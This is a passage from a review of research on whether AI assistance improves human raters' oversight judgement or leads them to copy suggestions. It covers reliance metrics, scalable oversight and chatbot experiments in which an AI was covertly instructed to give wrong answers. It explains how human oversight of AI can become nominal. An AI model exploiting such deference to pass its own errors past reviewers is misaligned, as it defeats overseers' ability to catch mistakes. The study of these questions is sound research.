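# Does AI assistance improve human overseers' judgement, or do they copy its suggestions?

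## Why a higher score with AI help does not show better judgement

Companies that build AI systems pay people, usually called raters, to judge what the systems produce. A rater reads a user's question and a chatbot's answer, then decides whether the answer is correct or safe, or which of two answers is better. When the judgement is used to train, test or monitor the AI, the rater is also an overseer, because the judgement then affects how the system behaves or whether anyone gets to use it.

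Training is the best-known use of human oversight. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters score or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers earn high predicted scores. This makes sense because judging an answer is usually faster and easier than writing a good one, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI noted in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Developers also use raters' verdicts before a release to estimate how often a model gets facts wrong or gives dangerous advice. After release, people may watch what the model does and step in.

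Raters' mistakes carry over into the model. Google DeepMind's safety researchers write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that raters who are tired, or who cannot follow an answer, may fall back on the rule that longer is better, and training then rewards length. Such rules become more tempting as the material gets harder. The same paper describes an AI that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that one of these contracts did what the client wanted, and all that work would yield a single rating. Code is also getting harder to check. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues typically spent around fifty minutes on each answer, and the researchers expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to assess the best models' work reliably. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026)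 points out that an AI agent may also act faster than anyone can review it.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge alone. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) used it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Some researchers now prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" could also mean covering a very large number of outputs. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody has documented a leading AI developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

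Most of these methods involve assisted evaluation, which means judging an AI output with help from an AI. A second AI can write a critique that points to a suspect clause in the long contract, so the lawyer has only a few lines to judge. Two copies of an AI can argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. An assistant can collect web pages and quotations and leave the conclusion to the rater, or it can give a verdict itself. A rater who uses a chat assistant has to steer some of the conversation. Bowman and colleagues encouraged their participants to ask for quotations from a text, the best arguments on each side, or a critique of the assistant's earlier replies. They also warned participants that the assistant tended not to contradict itself, so starting a new conversation could help. The assistant's suggestion is the answer or verdict it offers on one item.

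### The fact-checker whose score went up

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid online raters to fact-check sentences from a chatbot's answers, marking each one accurate or inaccurate. They also built an assistant that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and then gives a verdict on the whole sentence.

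Suppose the fact-checker works alone for a month, and someone who knows the right answers scores her work. The share she gets right is her unaided accuracy. The next month, a tool like this one shows her a verdict beside every sentence, and she gets a larger share right. That share is her assisted accuracy. Her employer concludes that the tool has made her a better fact-checker.

A reviewer who scores higher with an AI tool may be judging better. She may open the page the tool quotes, notice that the figure there is for a different year, and reject the tool's verdict. The tool may also lead her to a source she would never have found. But she may instead have stopped reading. If the tool is right more often than she was on her own, clicking "agree" on every sentence raises her score to the tool's, even if she knows nothing about the subject. A careful reader and someone who always clicks "agree"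 could therefore get the same score.

A rater who checks the tool's suggestions and one who copies them differ in how they handle the sentences the tool gets wrong. A good tool gets few sentences wrong, and a few items barely change an average over hundreds. So the better the tool is, the less the overall score shows about whether the rater is checking it.

In the sense that matters for these experiments, a rater copies when she adopts the AI's suggestions at a rate that does not depend on whether they are right. Counting how often she disagrees would therefore not show whether she is copying. A rater may seem to scrutinise the verdicts because she rejects one in five, but she is still copying if she chooses which ones to reject arbitrarily.

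A stricter employer might ask whether she and the tool together beat the tool alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, want researchers to apply roughly this standard to oversight methods by asking whether a method outperforms simple deference to the model under evaluation. This is a sensible minimum, but the same researchers describe a strategy that could meet it without any scrutiny: answer when you know the answer, and otherwise go along with the AI. Suppose the fact-checker knows a lot about football and the tool does not. If she uses her own answers on football and the tool's on everything else, the pair outscores either of them alone, though she has never examined one of the tool's arguments. Her football knowledge is a real contribution, but it stops helping once the tool learns about football, so it is a poor basis for supervising systems that keep improving.

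### Three meanings of "own judgement"

The question of whether the fact-checker is still using her own judgement could be about any of three abilities, and she could have one without the other two.

A rater might be able to discriminate between suggestions, meaning that she adopts right ones more often than wrong ones. To test this, an experimenter has to know which suggestions were right and count separately how often she adopts the right ones and the wrong ones. Following a wrong suggestion is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Reducing one can easily increase the other. For example, a warning that the tool makes mistakes may make a rater more suspicious of everything, so that she follows fewer wrong verdicts, rejects more right ones, and discriminates no better than before. A rater may also discriminate well without any help from the AI. If she rejects a wrong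 verdict on a sentence about a match because she watched the match, she would have judged that sentence correctly without the tool.

She might also find a right answer that the suggestion did not contain. For example, the tool marks a sentence as accurate and quotes a newspaper article, and she reads further down the article and finds the correction. Or a critique flags the wrong line of a program, and while looking at that line she spots the real bug two lines below. This is independent improvement, a gain that adopting the suggestion cannot explain. The clearest sign would be that she gives more correct answers than she does alone on items where the suggestion is wrong. She would have got some of those items right anyway, and a second look at a problem can fix an error even without help, so the experimenter needs a comparison group here as well.

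If the only possible answers are "accurate" and "inaccurate", discrimination is hard to distinguish from independent improvement, because rejecting a wrong verdict automatically gives the right answer. But when the answer is a number or a piece of text, a rater can see that the suggestion is wrong without knowing the right answer.

A withdrawal test measures how well raters judge without AI assistance after they have worked with it. Jain and colleagues suggest building assistance designed to teach raters, drawing on research on teaching. Help that raises a rater's score while she uses it may teach her nothing. Psychologists speak of cognitive offloading when a person hands a narrow subtask to a tool, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but keeps control of the overall problem. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast this with what they call cognitive surrender,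 in which the person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Surrender seems unlikely to teach much, but offloading done well does not guarantee learning either. Plenty of people use calculators intelligently and never get better at long division. Similarly, the fact-checker could become very good at spotting the tool's bad verdicts without getting any better at checking claims alone.

A reviewer's unaided skill may matter little if the AI tool is always available. It matters more if the tool can fail, or if someone has to judge whether to trust a new version of it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write, defend and test, treats unaided competence as a condition of effective review and recommends that reviewers maintain it through scheduled practice without AI.

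### Wanting an answer and wanting a check

Copying is often reasonable. Someone who wants to know whether two medicines interact, and has good reason to think the AI is more likely to be right than she is, should probably take its answer. Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is statistically better than the person may be the best policy available. Checking also takes time and effort. A rater paid per item may correctly judge that spending another five minutes on a sentence will seldom change her answer.

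The developer could use the assistant's verdicts without paying anyone, so it needs a human overseer for the cases that the assistant gets wrong. A rater who always agrees with the assistant approves every one of those errors. If the ratings are used for training, the model being trained learns the errors as though people had endorsed them. A rater who copies only some of the time will stop a few errors, but only by chance, and she will reject correct verdicts at the same rate.

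In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how much weight a layperson should give to agreement among several experts. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has heard the guru gains no further reason to believe him from hearing a follower. Goldman showed that this holds even if a follower sometimes disagrees with the guru, as long as he agrees just as often when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector", and a rater who copies an AI assistant fits the description. Her accuracy may be excellent, but her agreement gives no further reason to believe the assistant's verdict.

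Goldman also described two ways a second opinion can add support to the first. The second person can reach the opinion independently, as an eyewitness does who saw the event for himself. Or he can listen to the first person's reasons, think of objections that the first had not considered, and agree only after those objections fail. A fact-checker can research the sentence before she looks at the tool's verdict, or she can read the tool's evidence and try to refute it. Either way, her agreement adds support because she was in a position to catch an error.

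An organisation can lose the check that a human reviewer provides without noticing, because the reviewer is still there. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* raises the worry that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer, which could cancel the benefit of having a human involved. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives one warning sign, which is a reviewer who never overrides a machine that is known to make mistakes. This sign identifies only the most obvious cases, and would miss a reviewer who overrides at random. The paper also suggests having reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, which would give some evidence of what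 they thought without it.

Researchers have studied this question with several kinds of experiments. In reflection tests, people solve short reasoning problems with AI suggestions that the experimenter has deliberately made right or wrong. In answer-first designs, people answer before they see the AI's suggestion and may then revise. Other experiments are closer to real oversight work. Their participants include raters who check facts and safety, people who use chat assistants or AI-written critiques, and annotators who correct labels that an AI has already filled in. Withdrawal tests measure what people can do after the help stops.

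## How to measure copying, discrimination and independent improvement

Final scores alone cannot separate copying from better judgement, so an experimenter has to examine the answers item by item. The arithmetic is simplest when there are only two possible answers. Suppose the fact-checker decides whether a sentence is accurate, sees the tool's verdict, and then gives a final answer, always keeping her first answer if the tool agrees with it. Her score can then change only on sentences where she and the tool disagree. One of them must be right, so switching to the tool's answer gains her an item if the tool is right and loses her one if it is wrong.

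### The gain from following suggestions

The helpful switching rate is how often she switches when she was wrong and the suggestion is right. The harmful switching rate is how often she switches when she was right and the suggestion is wrong. Writing P for the share of all items, her gain in accuracy is:

gain = P(own answer wrong, suggestion right) × helpful switching rate − P(own answer right, suggestion wrong) × harmful switching rate

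Let *h* be her unaided accuracy and *a* the accuracy of the suggestions. Suppose that she and the tool err independently, so that she is no more likely to be wrong on the sentences the tool gets wrong than on any others. Then she is wrong and the tool right on (1 − *h*)*a* of the items, and she is right and the tool wrong on *h*(1 − *a*) of them. If she copies, both switching rates equal the same number, *s*, and the formula becomes:

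gain = *s*[(1 − *h*)*a* − *h*(1 − *a*)] = *s*(*a* − *ha* − *h* + *ha*) = *s*(*a* − *h*)

Copying raises an overseer's score exactly when the suggestions are more accurate than she is, and the gain grows the more often she copies.

This result holds even without independence. Items that she and the tool both get right count towards both *a* and *h*, so they cancel out in *a* − *h*. The difference therefore always equals the share of items that only the tool gets right minus the share that only she gets right. Independence does affect how her score divides between right and wrong suggestions.

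### Two raters with the same score

Suppose the fact-checker is right 60% of the time alone, the tool is right 80% of the time, and they err independently. Out of 100 sentences, both are right on 48 and both are wrong on 8. They disagree on the other 44, of which the tool is right on 32 and she is right on 12.

A copier with *s* = 0.5 switches to the suggestion in half of the cases where she disagrees with it, whether or not it is right. She makes 16 helpful switches and 6 harmful ones, so she ends with 60 + 16 − 6 = 70 right answers. On the 80 sentences where the suggestion is right, she gets 48 + 16 = 64 right, or 80%. On the 20 where it is wrong, she gets 12 − 6 = 6 right, or 30%.

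Another rater also starts at 60% but discriminates between right and wrong suggestions. She is hard to persuade and makes only 10 of the 32 helpful switches (31.25%), but no harmful ones. She also finishes with 70 right answers. She is right on 58 of the 80 sentences with right suggestions (72.5%) and 12 of the 20 with wrong ones (60%).

Her employer would see a ten-point improvement in both cases. But the copier catches 6 of the tool's 20 errors, while the discriminating rater catches 12, as many as she would have caught without the tool. Their scores would also differ if the tool became less accurate.

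The two conditional scores have short names. Accuracy on items where the AI is right is *q*1, and accuracy on items where it is wrong is *q*0. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define both, along with two quantities that describe what a human answer could add to the AI's. Opportunity is the share of all items on which the human is right and the AI is wrong. Risk is the share on which the human is wrong and the AI is right. They are related to the conditional scores as follows:

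opportunity = (1 − *a*) × *q*0

risk = *a* × (1 − *q*1)

human accuracy = *a* + opportunity − risk

For the copier, opportunity is 6% and risk is 16%, which gives 80 + 6 − 16 = 70. For the discriminating rater, opportunity is 12% and risk is 22%, which also gives 80 + 12 − 22 = 70.

Opportunity matters because it limits the accuracy anyone could later reach by combining the rater's final answer with the tool's verdict. A perfect referee, who always picks the right one if either is right, would have an accuracy of *a* plus the opportunity. With the fact-checker's unaided answers, the referee would reach 92%. With the copier's assisted answers, the referee would reach only 86%, although the copier scores ten points higher than she did alone. By copying, she replaced six right answers with the tool's wrong ones, and the right answers can't be recovered from the final data.

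Shi and colleagues score people against the answers that an AI model gives by itself, which can differ from the suggestions that the raters saw. A low *q*0 therefore shows that people fail on the same items as the model, but it does not prove that a particular wrong suggestion misled them.

### What the advice literature measures

Psychologists studied how people use advice well before the adviser was an AI. In their standard set-up, which they call a judge-advisor system, a "judge" makes a first estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

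weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a judge first guesses that 2,000 people attended a rally, an adviser says 4,000, and the judge's final guess is 3,000, the weight of advice is 0.5 because the judge moved half of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because it divides by the difference between them.

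A person can't move partway towards the system's answer on a yes-or-no question, so the nearest equivalent is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements on which the person switches to the system's answer. The copier switches on 22 of 44 disagreements (50%), and the discriminating rater switches on 10 of 44 (about 23%).

Neither weight of advice nor the switch fraction takes account of whether the advice was right. A rater with a switch fraction of 23% might be the discriminating rater in the example, or she might be a copier who switches only occasionally and without judging the advice. In the second case, her score would rise by only about 4.5 points, to 64.5%.

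*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) splits the switch fraction by whether the advice was right. Its "relative AI reliance" is how often the person switched to the advice when she was wrong at first and the advice was right, which is the same as the helpful switching rate. Its "relative self-reliance" is how often she kept her answer when she was right at first and the advice was wrong, which is one minus the harmful switching rate.

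| Measure | Fact-checker alone | Copier | Discriminating rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy when the suggestion is right (*q*1) | 60% | 80% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy when the suggestion is wrong (*q*0) | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Opportunity | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| Risk | 32% | 16% | 22% |
| Switch fraction | – | 50% | 23% |
| Relative AI reliance | – | 50% | 31.25% |
| Relative self-reliance | – | 50% | 100% |

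A copier's two reliance scores always add up to 100%, because one is *s* and the other is 1 − *s*. Any excess over 100% is therefore a simple measure of discrimination. Adding the scores is useful for checking published results, because either score can look respectable alone. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, and those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. The researchers took this as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance in the same group was 29.6%, so the two scores add up to 101.5%. These participants switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost exactly as they would if they were copying at a low rate.

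Even a clear difference between the two switching rates does not show that the rater examined the suggestion, because she may just know when she is guessing. Suppose the fact-checker knows the answer to 20 of the 100 sentences and guesses the other 80, getting half of those right, which again makes 60%. She keeps the answers she knows and takes the tool's verdict on everything else. If the tool is right on 80% of the sentences of each kind, she finishes with 20 + 64 = 84 right answers, four more than the tool. Her helpful switching rate is 100%, because all her wrong answers were guesses. Her harmful switching rate is 67%, because 8 of the 12 right answers that the tool contradicted were also guesses. Recchia and colleagues warned about this strategy, which produces a 33-point gap between the rates even if she reads none of the tool's reasoning. An experimenter can partly check for it by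 recording how confident people are in their first answers and comparing the switching rates among answers given with equal confidence.

### Following too much, or following on the wrong items

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance lead to contradictions. The copier scores 70% when the tool alone would have scored 80%, which suggests that she should have followed it more, but she also accepted wrong verdicts, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance. Accepting a wrong verdict can also be reasonable, if everything the rater could see suggested that the tool was more likely to be right than she was.

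Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They compare her score with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same item and both answers, knows how they relate statistically to the truth, and picks whichever answer has the higher expected score. They also calculate the best score this decision-maker could reach if required to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The difference between the two ideal scores is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The rest of the person's shortfall is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong items.

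In the running example, an ideal decision-maker who could tell which side was right in every disagreement would follow the tool on 32 of the 44 and score 92%. If she had to follow it on exactly 22, as the copier does, she would choose 22 where the tool was right and score 82%. The copier scores 70%, losing 10 points by following the tool too seldom (reliance loss) and 12 by following it on the wrong items. The discriminating rater follows the tool on only 10 disagreements and also scores 70%, but that is the highest score possible with 10 switches, so her entire 22-point shortfall is reliance loss.

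The two raters need different kinds of help. If the discriminating rater learned that the tool is right 80% of the time, she might trust it more without becoming less accurate. The same information could raise the copier's accuracy to 80% at most, by persuading her to copy everything. To do better than that, she needs help recognising which verdicts are wrong. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions and found that participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but that most of the loss came from poor discrimination.

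It is generous to assume that the ideal decision-maker is always right, because the sentence, the rater's answer and the verdict often don't show who is right. In those cases, even an ideal decision-maker can do no better than side with whichever source is more reliable overall. It is also hard to estimate how much the available information reveals, because an experiment with long texts may show each text only a few times. Guo and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound by treating every outcome in the data as predictable, and a lower bound by grouping similar items and calculating how well a single policy for each group would do.

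### Finding a third answer

Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker can choose only between the human's answer and the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues also exclude cases in which a person's final answer differs from both her initial answer and the AI's, because they see these as collaboration, not reliance. Excluding such cases is reasonable for measuring reliance, but it removes the best evidence of independent improvement.

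On the two-option task, *q*0 equals the rater's unaided accuracy on the items with wrong suggestions, multiplied by one minus her harmful switching rate, unless she corrects some of her own answers that the tool also got wrong. However well she discriminates, *q*0 can exceed her unaided accuracy on those items only if she makes such corrections.

With only two options, such a correction is hard to interpret. If the fact-checker and the tool both marked a sentence accurate and she then changes her mind, she may have found the error, or she may have distrusted the tool and switched to the only other answer. Suppose instead that she has to give the year of an event. She first writes 1987, the tool suggests 1989, and after reading the tool's source she correctly writes 1991. She cannot have got 1991 by adopting the suggestion, and she is unlikely to have hit it by chance.

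Raters can still answer multiple-choice questions correctly by luck. With four options, a rater who has correctly ruled out both her own first answer and the tool's has a 50% chance of guessing right. Guessing right is much harder when the answer is a number or free text. The clearest sign of independent improvement is therefore when raters on a task with many possible answers correct their own wrong answers despite a wrong suggestion.

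It is also rare, which makes it hard to measure. In the running example, she and the tool are both wrong on only 8 sentences in 100. If she corrected 2 of these, *q*0 would rise by 10 points but overall accuracy by only 2. An experiment with an accurate assistant therefore needs a great many items, or deliberately added errors, to detect the effect.

Researchers do not agree on what to call a correct final answer when both the person's first answer and the AI's advice were wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, lists the possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer under three labelling schemes. This outcome is appropriate reliance under one scheme, beneficial under-reliance under another, and unlabelled under the third. The review adds that there has been little research on whether such measures are valid across different kinds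 of task. Raw counts of each combination are a better basis for comparing studies than the labels.

### What can distort the measurements

All of these measures depend on knowing what the rater would have answered alone. Many experiments show the suggestion from the start, so a final answer that matches it may be the one the rater would have given anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the rater's first answer and the advice are the same.

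Match rates can even make a copier look discerning. The copier in the example matches 80% of the right verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones, so she seems slightly better at accepting the right ones. But without seeing any verdicts, she would have matched 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Copying halved the gap from twenty points to ten, and the remaining gap comes from her own knowledge. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), who use match rates in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that these rates can vary widely among people with the same overall accuracy. If a tool is right 70% of the time, people who finish with 70% accuracy may have matched its verdicts anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time.

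Asking people for an answer before showing them the suggestion solves this problem but has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may cling to their first answer, and that in many real jobs nobody records an independent judgement before the AI's output appears. Committing to an answer may also make people think harder, so an answer-first experiment could underestimate how much they copy at work. Alternatively, a separate group can judge the same items without help. This gives a fair estimate of unaided accuracy on each item, but it cannot show what any one assisted rater would have answered.

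Wrong suggestions also tend to occur on hard items. Shi and colleagues had groups of three unaided raters vote on each item. The groups were right on 62.5% of all items but on only 36.7% of those that one of the AI models got wrong. Suppose the fact-checker, still right 60% of the time overall, gets only 40% of the tool's error cases right when she works alone. If she ignored the tool completely, her *q*0 would be 40%. An analyst who compared this with her overall 60% would conclude that wrong suggestions had lowered her accuracy by 20 points, although they had no effect. The analyst needs to compare *q*0 with her unaided accuracy on the same items. Better still, the experimenter can prepare both a right and a wrong suggestion for every item and randomly assign which one each participant sees. Then the items with wrong suggestions are no harder on average than the rest.

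An answer-first design gives everyone a second look at the question, which can improve answers even without a suggestion. The discriminating rater made 10 helpful switches out of a possible 32. If people correct 10% of their mistakes when they reconsider without seeing a suggestion, about 3 of her 10 switches would have happened without the tool. A rater who arrives at a third answer may also have done so just by reconsidering. A reflection-only control, a comparison group that reconsiders its first answers without seeing any suggestion, shows how much of the improvement comes from thinking again.

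People usually choose when to consult a chat assistant. Suppose the fact-checker asks for help on the harder half of her sentences. Alone, she would get 40% of these right and 80% of the easier half. With the assistant, she gets 60% of the hard ones right. Someone comparing the sentences on which she used the assistant with the rest would see 60% against 80% and conclude that it lowered her accuracy by 20 points, although it raised her accuracy on the hard sentences by 20 points. The same comparison can also overstate the assistant's benefit, for example if careful workers consult it more often than careless ones. Researchers can avoid both errors by randomly assigning access to the assistant and comparing everyone in the two groups, including people who had access but never used it. This measures the effect of having access, which is usually smaller than the effect of using the assistant.

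Many assistants give a verdict and an explanation together, so either could have changed the rater's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates their effects by revealing them at different stages of one decision. Each extra stage gives the rater another look at the question, so this design also needs a reflection-only control.

Each of these designs deals with one problem and leaves the others in place, so a convincing experiment usually has to combine several.

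| Design | Confound it removes |
|---|---|
| The rater answers before seeing the suggestion | A match may be the rater's own answer |
| Chance decides whether the suggestion on each item is right or wrong | Wrong suggestions cluster on hard items |
| A comparison group reconsiders without seeing a suggestion | A second look helps by itself |
| Chance decides who has access to the assistant, and the analysis includes those who never use it | People choose when to consult |
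| The verdict appears first and the explanation later | Either one could have changed the answer |
| Answers are numbers or free text | Rejecting a wrong suggestion can give the right answer automatically |

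## Reflection tests with suggestions made right or wrong on purpose

In a reflection test, researchers randomly choose which items get a wrong suggestion. The items are short puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. They need no special knowledge, but many people get them wrong.

In one item, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The correct answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in five minutes and all the machines work at the same time. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, because it continues the pattern of matching numbers.

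Experimenters know in advance which wrong answer will tempt people, so they can make the AI suggest it. Participants can check a suggestion without expertise. For example, anyone who doubts an answer of 100 minutes can work out how long one machine takes. Participants also give a number rather than choose between two options.

### An optional chatbot with hidden instructions

Shaw and Nave, who introduced the idea of cognitive surrender, ran three reflection tests with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in total. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. The main samples had 359, 485 and 450 people, and another 81 people repeated the first study online. These add up to 1,375, three more than the stated total.

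Each participant answered seven reworded CRT items. A chat window next to each question ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, which participants could use as much as they liked or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some items, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation either way.

In Study 1, 121 people worked without the chatbot and got 45.8% of the items right. The other 238, who had access to it, got 71.0% right when the chatbot's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Compared with working without the chatbot, accuracy was 25 points higher with right suggestions and 14 points lower with wrong ones, although the abstract gives the second figure as 15.

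These figures include items on which participants never opened the chat. The published standard errors fit about 830 items of each kind, which is everything the 238 participants attempted. The roughly 450 consulted items of each kind would give larger errors. Participants consulted the chatbot on 54.4% of the items with right suggestions and 52.8% of those with wrong ones, so consulting it must have had a bigger effect than the 25-point rise and 14-point fall. If an unopened chat window makes no difference, dividing each effect by the share of items consulted gives a rise of about 46 points and a fall of about 27.

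Shaw and Nave also report that, across all the studies, correct responding was "over 16 times greater" when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. This is an odds ratio from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and between items. In Study 1, the percentage of correct answers was a little more than twice as high when the chatbot was right (71.0%) as when it was wrong (31.5%).

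### Why a match does not prove copying

When participants consulted the chatbot, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The second figure probably overstates copying, because the wrong suggestion was the same answer that people give on their own when they don't reflect. Someone who read the widget puzzle, thought "100 minutes" and then saw that answer in the chat would count as having followed the chatbot, even though it hadn't changed her answer. More than half of the unaided answers were wrong, so this probably happened often.

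The same problem affects how Shaw and Nave sort the consulted items with wrong suggestions. Across the studies, they classify 73.2% as cognitive surrender because the participant gave the chatbot's answer, and 19.7% as cognitive offloading because the participant rejected it and answered correctly. In the remaining 7.1%, the participant rejected it but still got the item wrong. This sorting relies on the final answer, which doesn't show how much thinking went into it. Someone who thinks hard about a puzzle and falls into its trap anyway is counted under surrender, and someone who already knew the answer and barely glanced at the chat is counted under offloading.

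The fall below the unaided score is much better evidence. Who had the chatbot and which items it got wrong were both decided at random, so the group with access would have got about 46% of those items right without it. They got 31.5%, which means that on at least 14 items in every 100, a wrong suggestion led to a wrong answer where people would otherwise have been right. There was also no independent improvement on balance, since that would have raised the score above 45.8%.

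An experimenter could avoid the confound by having the chatbot suggest a number that nobody would think of, such as 37 minutes. A match would then almost certainly mean that the person had copied it. But people might find an odd answer easier to reject, so the result would apply less well to plausible mistakes.

The 25-point rise on right suggestions is harder to interpret, because a participant could have reached the right answer in three ways. She may have copied the chatbot's answer without thinking. She may have read the explanation and realised that a single machine takes five minutes. Or opening the chat may have been enough to make her reread the question. Shaw and Nave had no reflection-only control to separate these possibilities.

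Comparing the rise with the fall gives a rough idea of how much of this was copying. Without the chatbot, participants got 54.2% of the items wrong and 45.8% right. Right suggestions raised accuracy by 25.2 points, or 46% of the wrong answers. Wrong suggestions lowered it by 14.3 points, or 31% of the right answers. If participants had only copied, these two shares would be equal. The gap suggests that they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent. But people who reread a puzzle may also correct themselves whatever the chatbot suggests, which would raise the first share and lower the second.

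### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Study 2, participants could use the chatbot on every item except one, which was placed at random and served as the baseline. About half of them had only 30 seconds per item, and late answers counted as wrong. The time limit lowered accuracy on the baseline item from 46.9% to 32.6%. Participants who had a time limit and used the chatbot at least twice answered 71.3% of items correctly when its suggestions were right and 12.1% when they were wrong.

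Shaw and Nave conclude that an accurate chatbot "buffered" the effect of time pressure. The chatbot kept scores well above what people managed alone, but it did not reduce the drop in accuracy under time pressure. In the pooled data from all the studies, that drop was 13.5 points both without the chatbot and with right suggestions.

Study 3 tested whether people would copy the chatbot less if they had a reason to be careful. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and was told after every item whether the answer was right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also accepted right answers slightly more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%. Shaw and Nave see this as evidence that motivated people check more and are better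 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, payment and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles themselves. On the baseline item, without the chatbot, the paid group scored 64.2% and the other group 42.4%. So when the chatbot was wrong, the paid participants were more likely to already have a right answer. The last two columns below are calculated as for Study 1.

| | Alone | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Share of wrong answers corrected | Share of right answers lost |
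|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 46% | 31% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 45% | 28% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 47% | 29% |

Payment and feedback hardly changed either share. Wrong suggestions lowered the paid group's score more (by 18.7 points against 11.7), because they had more right answers to lose. On these figures, the paid group scored higher because they reasoned better, and there is little sign that they handled the suggestions any better. Shaw and Nave's own test likewise found no significant difference between the effect of payment on items with right suggestions and its effect on items with wrong ones. But the baseline uses only one item per person, so the margins of error are wide enough to hide a real change of ten points or more.

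### Who resists a wrong suggestion

In Study 1, participants who reported more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, followed fewer of them, as did people who enjoy effortful thinking, at least in the pooled data. In Study 2, trust still predicted who followed the chatbot, but fluid intelligence did not.

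Neither finding is strong evidence of how carefully people examine suggestions. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot could have affected how much trust they reported. People with high fluid intelligence are probably better at solving CRT items on their own. Someone who has already worked out that the answer is five minutes can reject a suggestion of 100 minutes without being good at evaluating advice.

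Researchers also use the CRT to measure how inclined people are to deliberate, and these studies are easy to confuse with studies that give suggestions on the test itself. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, gave participants a three-item CRT for this purpose at the end of their third experiment. The AI's suggestions were for a separate task, labelling film reviews as positive or negative. CRT scores used this way can help show which people follow bad advice, but they cannot show whether advice changed anyone's reasoning on the CRT.

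Lu and colleagues mainly studied whether a second opinion makes people rely on AI more sensibly. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, some participants also saw another worker's judgement beside every AI verdict. When these workers mostly agreed with the AI, participants followed about 12 points fewer of its wrong verdicts but also rejected about 6 points more of its right ones. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, these changes would lower overall accuracy by about 1.5 points (0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6 = −1.5). They would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time. The study found no significant change in accuracy.

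A second opinion that disagreed with the AI made participants less likely to follow the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. The effect was about the same whether the researchers described the second opinion as coming from a person or from another AI. So participants caught more of the AI's errors, but mainly because they had become more suspicious in general.

Lu and colleagues then let people request a second opinion. They matched people who had asked at least once with people who had never had the option, using CRT scores, age, education and other characteristics. Among 31 pairs in which the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, those who asked followed 47% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 61% for their partners, and did not reject a significantly larger share of its right ones. That looks more like telling right verdicts from wrong ones, but the group is small, and people who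 ask for a second opinion may differ from others in ways the questionnaires didn't record.

### What participants knew about the chatbot

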